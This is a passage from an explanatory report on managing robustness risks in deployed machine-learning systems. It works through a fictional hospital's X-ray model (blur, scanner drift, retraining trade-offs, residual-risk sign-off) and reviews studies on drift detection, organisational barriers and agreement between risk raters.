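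Sensitivity cannot fall by more than 94 points, which limits the extra missed cases to 94 for the new scanner, 188 for motion blur, about 5 for wrong cropping and 0.09 for tampering. Motion blur had the highest limit, so the guess that it would lower sensitivity by 3 points deserved the most scrutiny. Testing the model on altered images could hardly change the score for tampering, because the main uncertainty there is how often attackers strike and whom they choose.

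### Finding underrated risks sooner

One remedy is to run a small, cheap screening test for every hazard before ranking them. ETSI recommends a similar step for security, using automatic scans to help analysts decide which parts of a system to prioritise. The hospital could take 50 blurred X-rays that show a collapsed lung and investigate further if the model flags 43 or fewer. With a true sensitivity of 82%, this test would trigger further investigation about four times in five. If sensitivity were 91%, as the radiographer guessed, it would raise a false alarm about one time in six. A loose threshold makes sense because a false alarm only leads to a fuller test.

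Screening delays the start of the ranking, and someone still has to confirm the diagnoses. Some hazards have no real images yet, so the team has to use simulated images. A bad result on simulated images is a reason to move a risk up the list, but a good result is not enough to move it down.

A second remedy is to reserve some of the testing for low-ranked risks. If the hospital set aside 40 of its 400 positive X-rays, it would have 180 each for the scanner and blur instead of 200. The interval around a sensitivity of 84% would widen only from about ±5.1 to ±5.4 points. Forty images can reveal only a large drop in sensitivity, but that is what the reserve is meant to catch. If the team chooses the low-ranked risk at random, it avoids relying on the judgement that may have misranked it.

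The team can rank hazards by uncertainty as well as by expected loss. ETSI suggests giving likelihoods as intervals, which are wider when people are less sure and should narrow with testing. The hospital originally estimated 5 to 20 cases for the scanner and 2 to 20 for blur, so ranking by uncertainty would have put blur first for testing. However, these ranges are also guesses, and the measured loss for blur, 24 cases, was outside its range.

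ETSI advises managers to weigh the effort of testing against how much the result could affect the overall risks, whether or not the test finds a problem. A wide range alone does not justify a test. If the hospital would do the same thing after any result, it should spend the money on a different test.

### Correcting the model and testing it again

The developers now retrain the model on blurred X-rays, and its sensitivity under blur rises from 82% to 90%. On ordinary images, it falls from 94% to 93%. Blur affects about 200 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs a year, and about 695 appear on ordinary images, so

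$$200\times0.08=16\text{ misses avoided},\qquad 695\times0.01\approx7\text{ misses added}.$$

The hospital misses about 9 fewer cases overall, assuming the results for A, C and D stay the same. If sensitivity on ordinary images had fallen by more than 2.3 points, the retraining would have done more harm than good. Even with a net benefit, about 7 patients a year whom the old model would have flagged now have to wait, so someone with clinical authority should approve the trade-off.

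Medical-device makers must check that each safety measure works, adds no new risks and does not affect other risks, as van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (2022). They then estimate the remaining risk again. Software engineers do a similar check called regression testing, retesting a changed system to make sure nothing else has broken.

A one-point loss in sensitivity is easy to miss. Even with 1,000 positive X-rays, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 93% is about ±1.6 points. Running the old and new versions on the same images and counting the disagreements makes a small loss easier to detect. If the new version misses 15 cases that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed, the net loss of 10 cases is much stronger evidence of a decline than the same difference between two separate samples.

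The hospital also needs new blurred images for the retest, which could take a year to collect. If the model then correctly flagged 180 of 200 images, a sensitivity of 90%, the verdict would still be "unsettled", because a pass requires 189.

The assumption that the other risks stay the same needs testing too, especially for the new scanner. In the experiments by Ford and colleagues, training on noise made a classifier worse in fog. The revised list shows what the hospital expects if the assumption holds:

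| Risk | Guessed extra misses a year | After testing | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B. Motion blur** | 6 | 24 (14 to 36) | 8 (2 to 18) |
| **A. New scanner vendor** | 10 | 10 (6 to 16) | 10, not retested |
| **C. Wrong cropping** | 2 | 2, not tested | 2, not tested |
| **D. Deliberate tampering** | 0.09 | 0.09, not tested | 0.09, not tested |
| **Loss on ordinary images** | 0 | 0 | 7 |
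| **Total** | 18 | 36 | 27 |

After the retraining, the new scanner ranks first again. The failed cut-off in the study by Chapagai and colleagues suggests that a separate cut-off for this scanner might restore sensitivity without retraining, although it would probably cause more false alarms. The hospital still needs the comparison with the other site's older scanners before trying this.

A model may lose less accuracy on ordinary images if developers make it less sensitive mainly to the changes they expect. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, tried this with 128 measurements from gas sensors, whose readings drift over time. Landers estimated four main directions of drift before deployment and trained the model to react less to changes in those directions, with a weaker restriction on all others. This model kept substantially more accuracy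 than one trained to react less to every change equally. Image models have many more inputs, so it is unclear how well the method would work for X-rays.

### Events that should reopen a stage

Some later events make earlier results out of date, but the team doesn't always have to start from the beginning:

| Event | Example | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| **New data source** | Staff begin using portable scanners | Identification |
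| **Changed use** | The children's ward asks to use the model | Operating conditions, then identification |
| **Incident** | The model misses a collapsed lung and treatment starts late | Identification if no entry covers the cause, otherwise ranking |
| **Model update** | The developers deliver a retrained version | Testing, then ranking |
| **Changed frequency** | The new scanners take 40% of X-rays instead of 10% | Ranking |
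| **Detected drift** | Software reports that images no longer resemble earlier ones | Testing, to measure the effect |

A change in frequency takes the least work to handle, because the hospital can calculate its effect without running the model again. If the new scanners take 40% of X-rays, hazard A causes 40 extra missed cases a year instead of 10.

A model update requires new tests even if the images stay the same. Landers shows that gradual drift can be almost harmless for one model and damaging for another, because its effect on a model's score depends on two things multiplied together:

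$$\text{rate of change in the score}=J_f(X_t)\,\dot X_t.$$

Here $\dot X_t$ is how fast the inputs are changing, and $J_f(X_t)$ is how steeply the model's score responds to them. Suppose the contrast of the hospital's X-rays rises by 0.2 units. If one model's score changes by 0.1 per unit of contrast, it moves by only 0.02, but if another model's score changes by 2 per unit, it moves by 0.4, which could easily take a patient across the cut-off. The measured drops therefore apply only to the version of the model that was tested.

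Some changes happen without an obvious event. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) recommends reviews at fixed intervals and extra reviews when, for example, a new risk emerges or the rate of adverse events changes. According to van Vroonhoven, manufacturers must look for such information instead of waiting for complaints. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* lists actions from NIST's guidance, including keeping a database that records each system change, the reason for it, and how the team made, tested and deployed it. Without such a record, a hospital may not know which test results still apply.

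### Why drift does not reveal its own effect

Drift is easy to detect because software can compare this month's images with last year's without using any diagnoses. But the size of a drift is a poor predictor of how much damage it does.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals with unfamiliar scanners. By two common measures, the shift at both hospitals was about 25 times the normal variation. The model's AUROC (how well it ranks tumours above normal tissue) fell by about 0.25 at one hospital. It rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other, even though the shift there was about twice as large by a third measure. Ranking the hospitals by that third measure would have placed the one where the model improved above the one where it got worse.

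*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found a similar case in the Adult Income dataset, where the inputs shifted substantially but the model's accuracy improved. The paper calls a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 points on 1,280 examples, more than chance would usually explain. This rule tests for statistical evidence of harm, so a shift it labels "benign" may still be unsafe. For example, a 4-point fall in sensitivity across all the hospital's X-rays would count as benign but mean 40 more missed cases a year.

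### Counterfactual model testing

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how a shift affects a model's performance before the correct answers arrive. The main example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music-streaming subscription. If recorded listening falls, customers may be losing interest, which makes them more likely to cancel, or a fault in the data pipeline may have replaced some customers' activity with zeros while their behaviour stayed the same. The model receives similar numbers in both cases, but the effect on its performance can be very different.

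Existing methods usually assume one kind of change. Leest and colleagues tried two of them on simulated versions of the streaming problem and compared their estimates of the model's F1 score with the true score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct. The average errors were:

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming customers changed | Assuming the recording changed |
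|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers became less active** | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| **A fault set half the activity records to zero** | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| **Both** | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, or both changes happened together, it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

The new method reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known answers:

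1. Find out from the pipeline's own records what has gone wrong, such as the share of records with missing values.
2. Create the same fault in the older data.
3. Give each older record a weight so that the mix of customers matches the current one, using only variables that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known answers. This gives an estimate of current performance.
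5. Repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference is the estimated gain from that repair.

The hospital could use this method if its archive began compressing images more heavily. The hospital would compress old X-rays with known diagnoses in the same way. If the share of patients over 70 had also risen from 20% to 30%, it would count each older patient in the old data 1.5 times and each younger one 0.875 times to match. The hospital could then run the model on these images to estimate how many collapsed lungs the model now misses, without waiting for new diagnoses. The method would not work for a new scanner, because the hospital has no way to turn old X-rays into images from that scanner.

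Leest and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with simulated faults. On twelve prediction tasks with missing data, its estimates of F1 were off by an average of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Assuming no change gave an average error of 4.8 points, and adjusting only for the population gave 4.0. The method was usually the most accurate, but for missing data in a loan-default problem, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

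In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, with five faults added, the size of a fault was a poor guide to whether it was worth repairing. In week 6, a large share of customer profiles failed to load, but repairing this would have helped little, and a changed payment code mattered more. In week 9, correcting the currency units would have helped by far the most. The method identified this repair, but a version that ignored changes in the customers predicted that it would do slight harm. By week 12, restoring out-of-date activity data would have lowered F1, because the loss in sensitivity would have outweighed the gain in precision. A hospital should therefore estimate how a repair will affect sensitivity before assuming that cleaner data will help.

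The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Weighting the old data works only if similar customers still behave as they used to, which may no longer have been true. The main results also depend on the assumption that engineers had correctly identified every fault. When Leest and colleagues left some faults unidentified, the errors grew. They have not tried the method on images or in a working service, so a hospital should still check the estimates against confirmed diagnoses when those arrive.

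### Recording and accepting the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after testing and correction, and the hospital has to judge it for each hazard and for the whole system. Van Vroonhoven explains that several small risks can add up to an unexpectedly large one even if each is acceptable alone. Device makers therefore set criteria for the overall risk in advance and weigh that risk against the device's benefits. If the risk is still too high, they can add safeguards, restrict the intended use or abandon the product.

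The hospital's senior doctors had said they would accept at most 12 extra missed cases a year from the new scanners and motion blur combined. After retraining, the total is 18, so nobody should sign off. But the new scanners will take only 2,000 X-rays a year, or five or six a day. If a radiologist reads those immediately, whatever the model's score, the new scanners no longer delay treatment. Immediate reading also covers blurred X-rays from the new scanners, which the hospital has never tested.

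Motion blur then accounts for 8 cases, which is within the limit, but its range of 2 to 18 extends above it. The limit also does not cover the 7 extra misses on ordinary images, which nobody expected when the doctors set it. The doctors have to decide whether to accept those misses as well.

In van Vroonhoven's account, top management sets the policy for what is acceptable, and people with the appropriate authority sign the final report. In the hospital, this could be the medical director, after consulting the senior doctors. The entry for motion blur might read:

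- **Residual risk:** about 8 extra missed cases a year (2 to 18)
- **Evidence:** 180 of 200 blurred X-rays flagged by the retrained model, verdict unsettled
- **Conditions:** existing scanners only, with the current cut-off
- **Accepted by:** the medical director, for six months, while staff collect more blurred X-rays
- **Reopen if:** the model or cut-off changes, blur becomes more common, or a missed case harms a patient

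Manufacturers also have to tell users about significant residual risks. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes this disclosure from safety instructions, which tell people what to do. For example, "the model misses more collapsed lungs on blurred X-rays" discloses a risk, and "read blurred X-rays first" is an instruction. Radiologists who receive only the instruction may treat an unflagged blurred X-ray as reassuring, so they need the disclosure too.

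## What happens when organisations apply the stages

The hospital in the example is fictional, so its records are complete and its staff answer every question. Real organisations are harder to study. Surveys show what practitioners think, and interviews and case studies describe how a few teams work. Only a handful of studies measure anything, such as whether two people give the same risk the same score.

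### What practitioners say they want

Owotogbe and colleagues conducted the opinion survey that deals most directly with robustness. They screened 2,890 research records, kept 74 and used those to derive 43 requirements for a robustness audit, which checks whether the evidence supports a robustness claim. The requirements include a defined scope, a prioritised record of unresolved problems, and reassessment after important changes, so they overlap with much of what the stages cover.

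In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were a 4 or 5 and 5.9% were a 1 or 2. Agreement was lowest, at 71.9%, for the requirement to involve people in the audit according to how exposed they are to failures.

Such even support is weak evidence of the respondents' priorities, because nobody had to choose between requirements or pay for them, and few people would object to checking the quality of test data. The respondents were also fairly new to the work. About 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied.

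The 586 written comments are more useful because they show where people disagreed. Some respondents wanted the requirements to depend on an auditor's access to the model, since an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot explain what went wrong inside it. Others objected to treating a safeguard as evidence of robustness before anyone had measured its effect.

Cost was another concern, and one respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". Building robustness checks into everyday development had the highest agreement of the 16 categories (86.2%) but also attracted some of the clearest objections. Several respondents seemed to agree with the aim, but they doubted that every organisation needs, or can afford, the mature automated pipelines it might involve.

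Two respondents noticed that the list left out models, data and services from other companies. Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement to cover them, but too late for anyone to rate it. They have not yet tried the requirements in real audits, and they say high agreement does not show that using them would improve an audit or make a system more robust.

### Hazards that occur together

A register lists hazards one by one, but they can occur together. Researchers in a laboratory can study one kind of attack by itself, whereas Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk Assessment in AI System Engineering* that weaknesses to attack are commonly mixed with drift in working systems.

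It can be hard to tell an attack from an accident. For *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had seen anyone get around their AI systems. Twenty-four said they had, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Two of the five cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

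Another respondent described a model that got worse as if someone had poisoned its training data, but the cause was a badly configured filter that had left one family of malware over-represented. In a third case, the workers who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The result might have looked like ordinary careless labelling to a data scientist.

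A risk register would probably give poor labelling and sabotage separate rows and owners. If the hospital's model suddenly missed more collapsed lungs, the security officer might blame a scanner while the head of radiology suspected tampering, and neither might investigate. It would be safer to make one person responsible for investigating any fall in sensitivity, whatever the cause.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, similarly covers deliberate and accidental corruption under one definition. It calls for the people who simulate attacks to work very closely with those who run ordinary tests. Ordinary tests can reveal a general fall in performance whether bad weather or an enemy caused it. They are much less likely to reveal a backdoor, a weakness planted in the training data that has no effect until an attacker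 uses the right trigger.

Combinations can also make the total risk larger than the sum of the rows. The hospital expects about 20 collapsed lungs a year on blurred X-rays from the new scanner. Adding the two measured drops in sensitivity (10 and 12 percentage points) gives about 4 extra misses among those 20, but if the model missed all 20, about 19 of the misses would be extra. The difference of roughly 14 cases is larger than the hospital's whole estimate for the new scanner.

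A team can't test every combination of hazards, since even 24 hazards make 276 pairs. It can add a column to the register for hazards that make each other worse, and test the pairs likely to occur together.

Another option is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method that examines how the parts of a system, including people, control each other and receive feedback. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applies it, alongside failure mode and effects analysis, to the development of text-to-image models. STPA may suit interacting hazards better because it doesn't focus on particular points of failure. It also doesn't focus on likelihood, so a team would still need another method to rank risks.

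### Testing tools that stop being maintained

Teams often test robustness with open-source software, and they may need the same software again years later, after a model update. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) measured how long developers keep working on such tools. Of the 28 they found on the code-sharing website GitHub, only five were active on 21 January 2026, meaning that someone had changed the main version of the code in the previous 180 days. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it.

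The estimated median time from a tool's first code change to inactivity was 40.63 months, including the 180 days without changes that define inactivity. About 92% of tools were still active after one year, but only 30% after five.

A tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is maintained. CleverHans, a library for simulating attacks, had more than 6,400 stars from GitHub users, the most of any tool in the study, but it was inactive. It may still be usable, because finished software can work for years without changes, but it may not work with newer versions of the libraries it depends on, and it will not include newer attacks.

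For each test, a team should record the exact versions of the tool and libraries it used. The hospital should also save the altered X-rays. It could then run a new model on the same images even if the program that made them no longer worked.

The available tools would not help much with the hospital's two main risks. Most deal only with deliberate attacks, and 89.1% of the attacks they support are evasion attacks on finished models. The search for tools covered only Python projects and at most ten results per search term, so it may have missed some tools for natural changes such as blur.

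### When different teams own different stages

Most evidence about problems inside organisations comes from interviews. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports on interviews with machine learning practitioners from six companies. The practitioners discussed social and ethical risks, not robustness specifically, but the organisational problems they described could easily affect robustness work too.

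Ethicists and social scientists outside the product team often found the risks, but engineers and product managers controlled the changes that would reduce them. One interviewee said the people who assess a component may have no power to act on what they find. Another did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that the data for simulated attacks were representative.

Pressure to release makes this worse. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and an AI ethics analyst said it could be hard to get those teams to reduce risks because they just wanted to launch. Some fixes take months or years, and there were no clear rules about which could wait, so the decision depended on the product team's priorities and resources.

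Other studies describe similar barriers. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) lists separate, poorly connected departments among industry interviewees' challenges. Six of its interviewees also mentioned too little time or too few resources to test for bias and reduce it. In a survey of 15 people described in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), five responses mentioned organisational barriers or difficulty getting access to data. Some respondents also feared expensive rework if a compliance problem emerged late.

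Responsibility is unclear when a risk is marked "test" but has no tester, or when a model fails a test and goes into use unchanged without anyone having accepted the risk. Owotogbe and colleagues give as one of their requirements a written rule on who investigates a problem, who decides on the correction and who approves continued use. In the survey, 83.6% of respondents agreed with this requirement.

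The new-scanner entry in the hospital's register needs more than its owner's name. It should name who will retrain the model, who will decide how many delayed diagnoses are acceptable, and someone outside the development team who can postpone the release. The head of radiology owns the entry but cannot retrain the model. The developers can, but they should not decide how many delays are acceptable.

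### When "risk" means different things

A product manager quoted in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* said that sociologists think about harm, whereas engineers often think about failure. Both views are useful, but they can lead to different rankings. In the hospital's original table, wrong cropping lowered sensitivity by 40 percentage points and motion blur by only 3. An engineer concerned with how often the model fails on an affected image would rank cropping first, while a radiologist concerned with delayed diagnoses would rank blur first because it affects 40 times as many images.

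Similar misunderstandings occur throughout development. According to *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), Nahar and colleagues carried out 45 interviews at 28 organisations and found that data scientists and engineers often had different assumptions, priorities and vocabulary. Model requirements were often vague or changed over time. The original study, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), adds that smaller organisations and those new to machine learning struggled more but had little advice to draw on.

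When people who agree on all the facts argue at length about a risk score, it is one sign that the score combines several separate judgements. The remedy is to write down separately how often the condition occurs, how often the model then fails and what happens to the patient. People can still disagree, but they can see which of the three they disagree about.

However, some interviewees in the six-company study liked having flexible definitions, because a fixed definition might exclude new kinds of harm. The hospital could define "risk" strictly for the ranked list but let staff add any concern to the register, even one that doesn't fit the columns.

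### When suppliers withhold information

A company that buys a model without knowing how the supplier trained it may also not hear when the supplier changes it. Owotogbe and colleagues' 44th requirement is that an audit should identify external components, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the system, and state how limited access weakens the conclusion.

A hospital can test a bought model without seeing inside it, but missing information can still make the result unreliable. Suppose the X-rays the hospital borrowed to test the new scanner were already in the supplier's training data. The measured sensitivity of 84% would then probably be too high, and the hospital could not tell on its own. It should ask the supplier whether the other hospital contributed data. If the supplier refuses to answer, the hospital should treat that as a limit on what the test can establish.

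A bill of materials can help with the rest. For software, it lists components and the other software they depend on. Versions for AI also list the models, datasets and settings. A hospital could use the list to see which test results to question after a supplier replaces a component, provided the supplier keeps it up to date.

### When documents do not change the tests

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this problem, from inside an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles. Its products are not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare for the law. In a 90-minute workshop in November 2025, seven developers and a product owner discussed 14 requirements drawn from the Act. They placed a plan for meeting each one on a chart of impact against effort.

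The developers rated the formal risk management that Article 9 requires as low impact and high effort, a combination the chart labelled "Money Pit". They said they already looked for risks while debugging, testing and reviewing code, and they thought the formal process mainly served auditors. They mostly rated the group of requirements that included robustness as high impact and high effort, so they valued robustness work but not the process meant for choosing which robustness work to do.

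The company already had a certified management system for AI, with its own risk management. One of the actions planned after the workshop was to tell the development team about this system.

Logging went much better. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the developers already wanted records to help them investigate customers' complaints, so they installed one tool for both purposes. The planned risk management actions included a similar link, using monitoring data to identify risks.

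The study is small. Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer, although an outside facilitator helped run the workshop. Afterwards, one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil", but the study did not measure whether the products became more reliable.

Organisations may also document safeguards that they don't carry out. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls. They tended to disagree when documents described a check, such as a vulnerability scan, but no automatic step enforced it. They settled unclear cases by giving the lower score, which is sensible for a hazard register too. If the "existing safeguard" column lists staff checks of every cropped X-ray, someone should be able to produce a record of those checks.

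Published documents are even weaker evidence, because some companies may do more than they publish. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examines the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge in public, but does not assess what they do about those risks.

To check whether its documents influence its testing, a team can pick five recent tests and ask which entry in the ranked list led to each one. It can then pick five entries and ask what would have been different without them. If nobody can answer, the testing has probably become separate from the documents.

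### Whether two people give the same score

A risk ranking is hard to defend if it depends mainly on who did the rating. Several studies have measured how much raters agree, and their results vary widely.

*Farsight* (2024) reports some of the worst agreement among raters. Seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters per harm. They rated on a four-point scale whether they agreed that each harm was likely and that it was severe. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

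Other studies found much better agreement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. After practising on two examples, eight raters scored the threats on 21 specific factors, and the researchers calculated the overall severity level from those scores. The calculated level matched an earlier rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). In *SAFARI* (2026), two trained safety engineers reviewed existing hazard and risk assessments for cars and agreed on about 90% of them. Agreement is easier to reach this way than when people produce their assessments independently.

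These percentages are not directly comparable with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two people each call 90% of hazards "severe", they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.44. The tasks also differed between studies, so specific questions and practice may not have caused the better results, though both take little effort to try.

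Experts sometimes disagree systematically. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three experts who rated AI responses about mental health, including how well each response kept appropriate boundaries. In 163 of the 170 cases where one expert gave a 4 for boundaries, another gave the same response a 2. Averaging their scores to 3 would hide their different standards. The team would learn more by asking both experts to explain their scores for the same response.

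Assessors whose scores differ by only one point can still rank risks differently. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, two assessors of security controls gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one point of each other in 96.7%. The hospital's risk priority numbers were 8 for wrong cropping (4 × 2 × 1) and 20 for tampering (4 × 1 × 5). If a second rater scored cropping one point higher on both occurrence and detection, its number would rise to 24 (4 × 3 × 2), above tampering.

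Agreement is probably hardest to reach on rare events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about a wide range of AI risks. They disagreed more about risks such as dangerous capabilities, which have no past frequencies to guide an estimate. The hospital has the same difficulty with tampering. It should have two people score each risk separately before they meet, and keep both scores if the discussion doesn't settle the difference.

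### Whether the stages themselves help

None of this shows that a team using the stages will have fewer failures than a team that just tests whatever worries it. Owotogbe and colleagues leave a comparison of audits with and without their requirements to future work. Schnitzer and colleagues only simulated the use of their process in the power-grid case. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos had no comparison group, and they studied attitudes and plans, not failures. The interviews in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* don't show it either, because the practitioners had no expertise in the safety-engineering methods and gave their first impressions after introductions of about five minutes each.

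Comparing companies that already use the stages with companies that do not would be misleading. Companies that keep careful records may also have more money, better engineers or safer products. They may also appear to have more failures because they notice more of them.

A fairer test would give 20 teams the same model, with 12 known weaknesses, and the same number of hours. Half the teams, chosen at random, would follow the stages, and the rest could work as they liked. The researchers would then count the weaknesses each team found, giving more weight to the dangerous ones. If the number found typically varied by about two between teams, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of three weaknesses between the groups' averages but would probably miss a difference of one.

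It isn't obvious which group would win. The startup's developers may be right that they find many risks while debugging, and a team that spends half its time on a register has less time to test. A bad early guess can also misdirect the tests, as the hospital's ranking of motion blur showed. But people who test whatever worries them may keep returning to familiar problems, and nobody can see what they left out.

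Given the lack of evidence that the stages reduce failures, the best argument for them is that they make decisions traceable. When the blur test went badly, the hospital could look up who had guessed a drop of 3 percentage points and what they had based it on. It could then check that person's other guesses. Without a record, it would have known only that the model did badly on blurred X-rays. A regulator, or a patient whose diagnosis came late, could also find out who had accepted the risk and why.

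This argument supports keeping records, but not necessarily a long process with many forms. In the startup, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources. Records are also useless if nobody consults them. For a low-risk system, it may be enough to record each decision in one line that gives the risk, the test or the reason for not testing, the result and the decision-maker's name.
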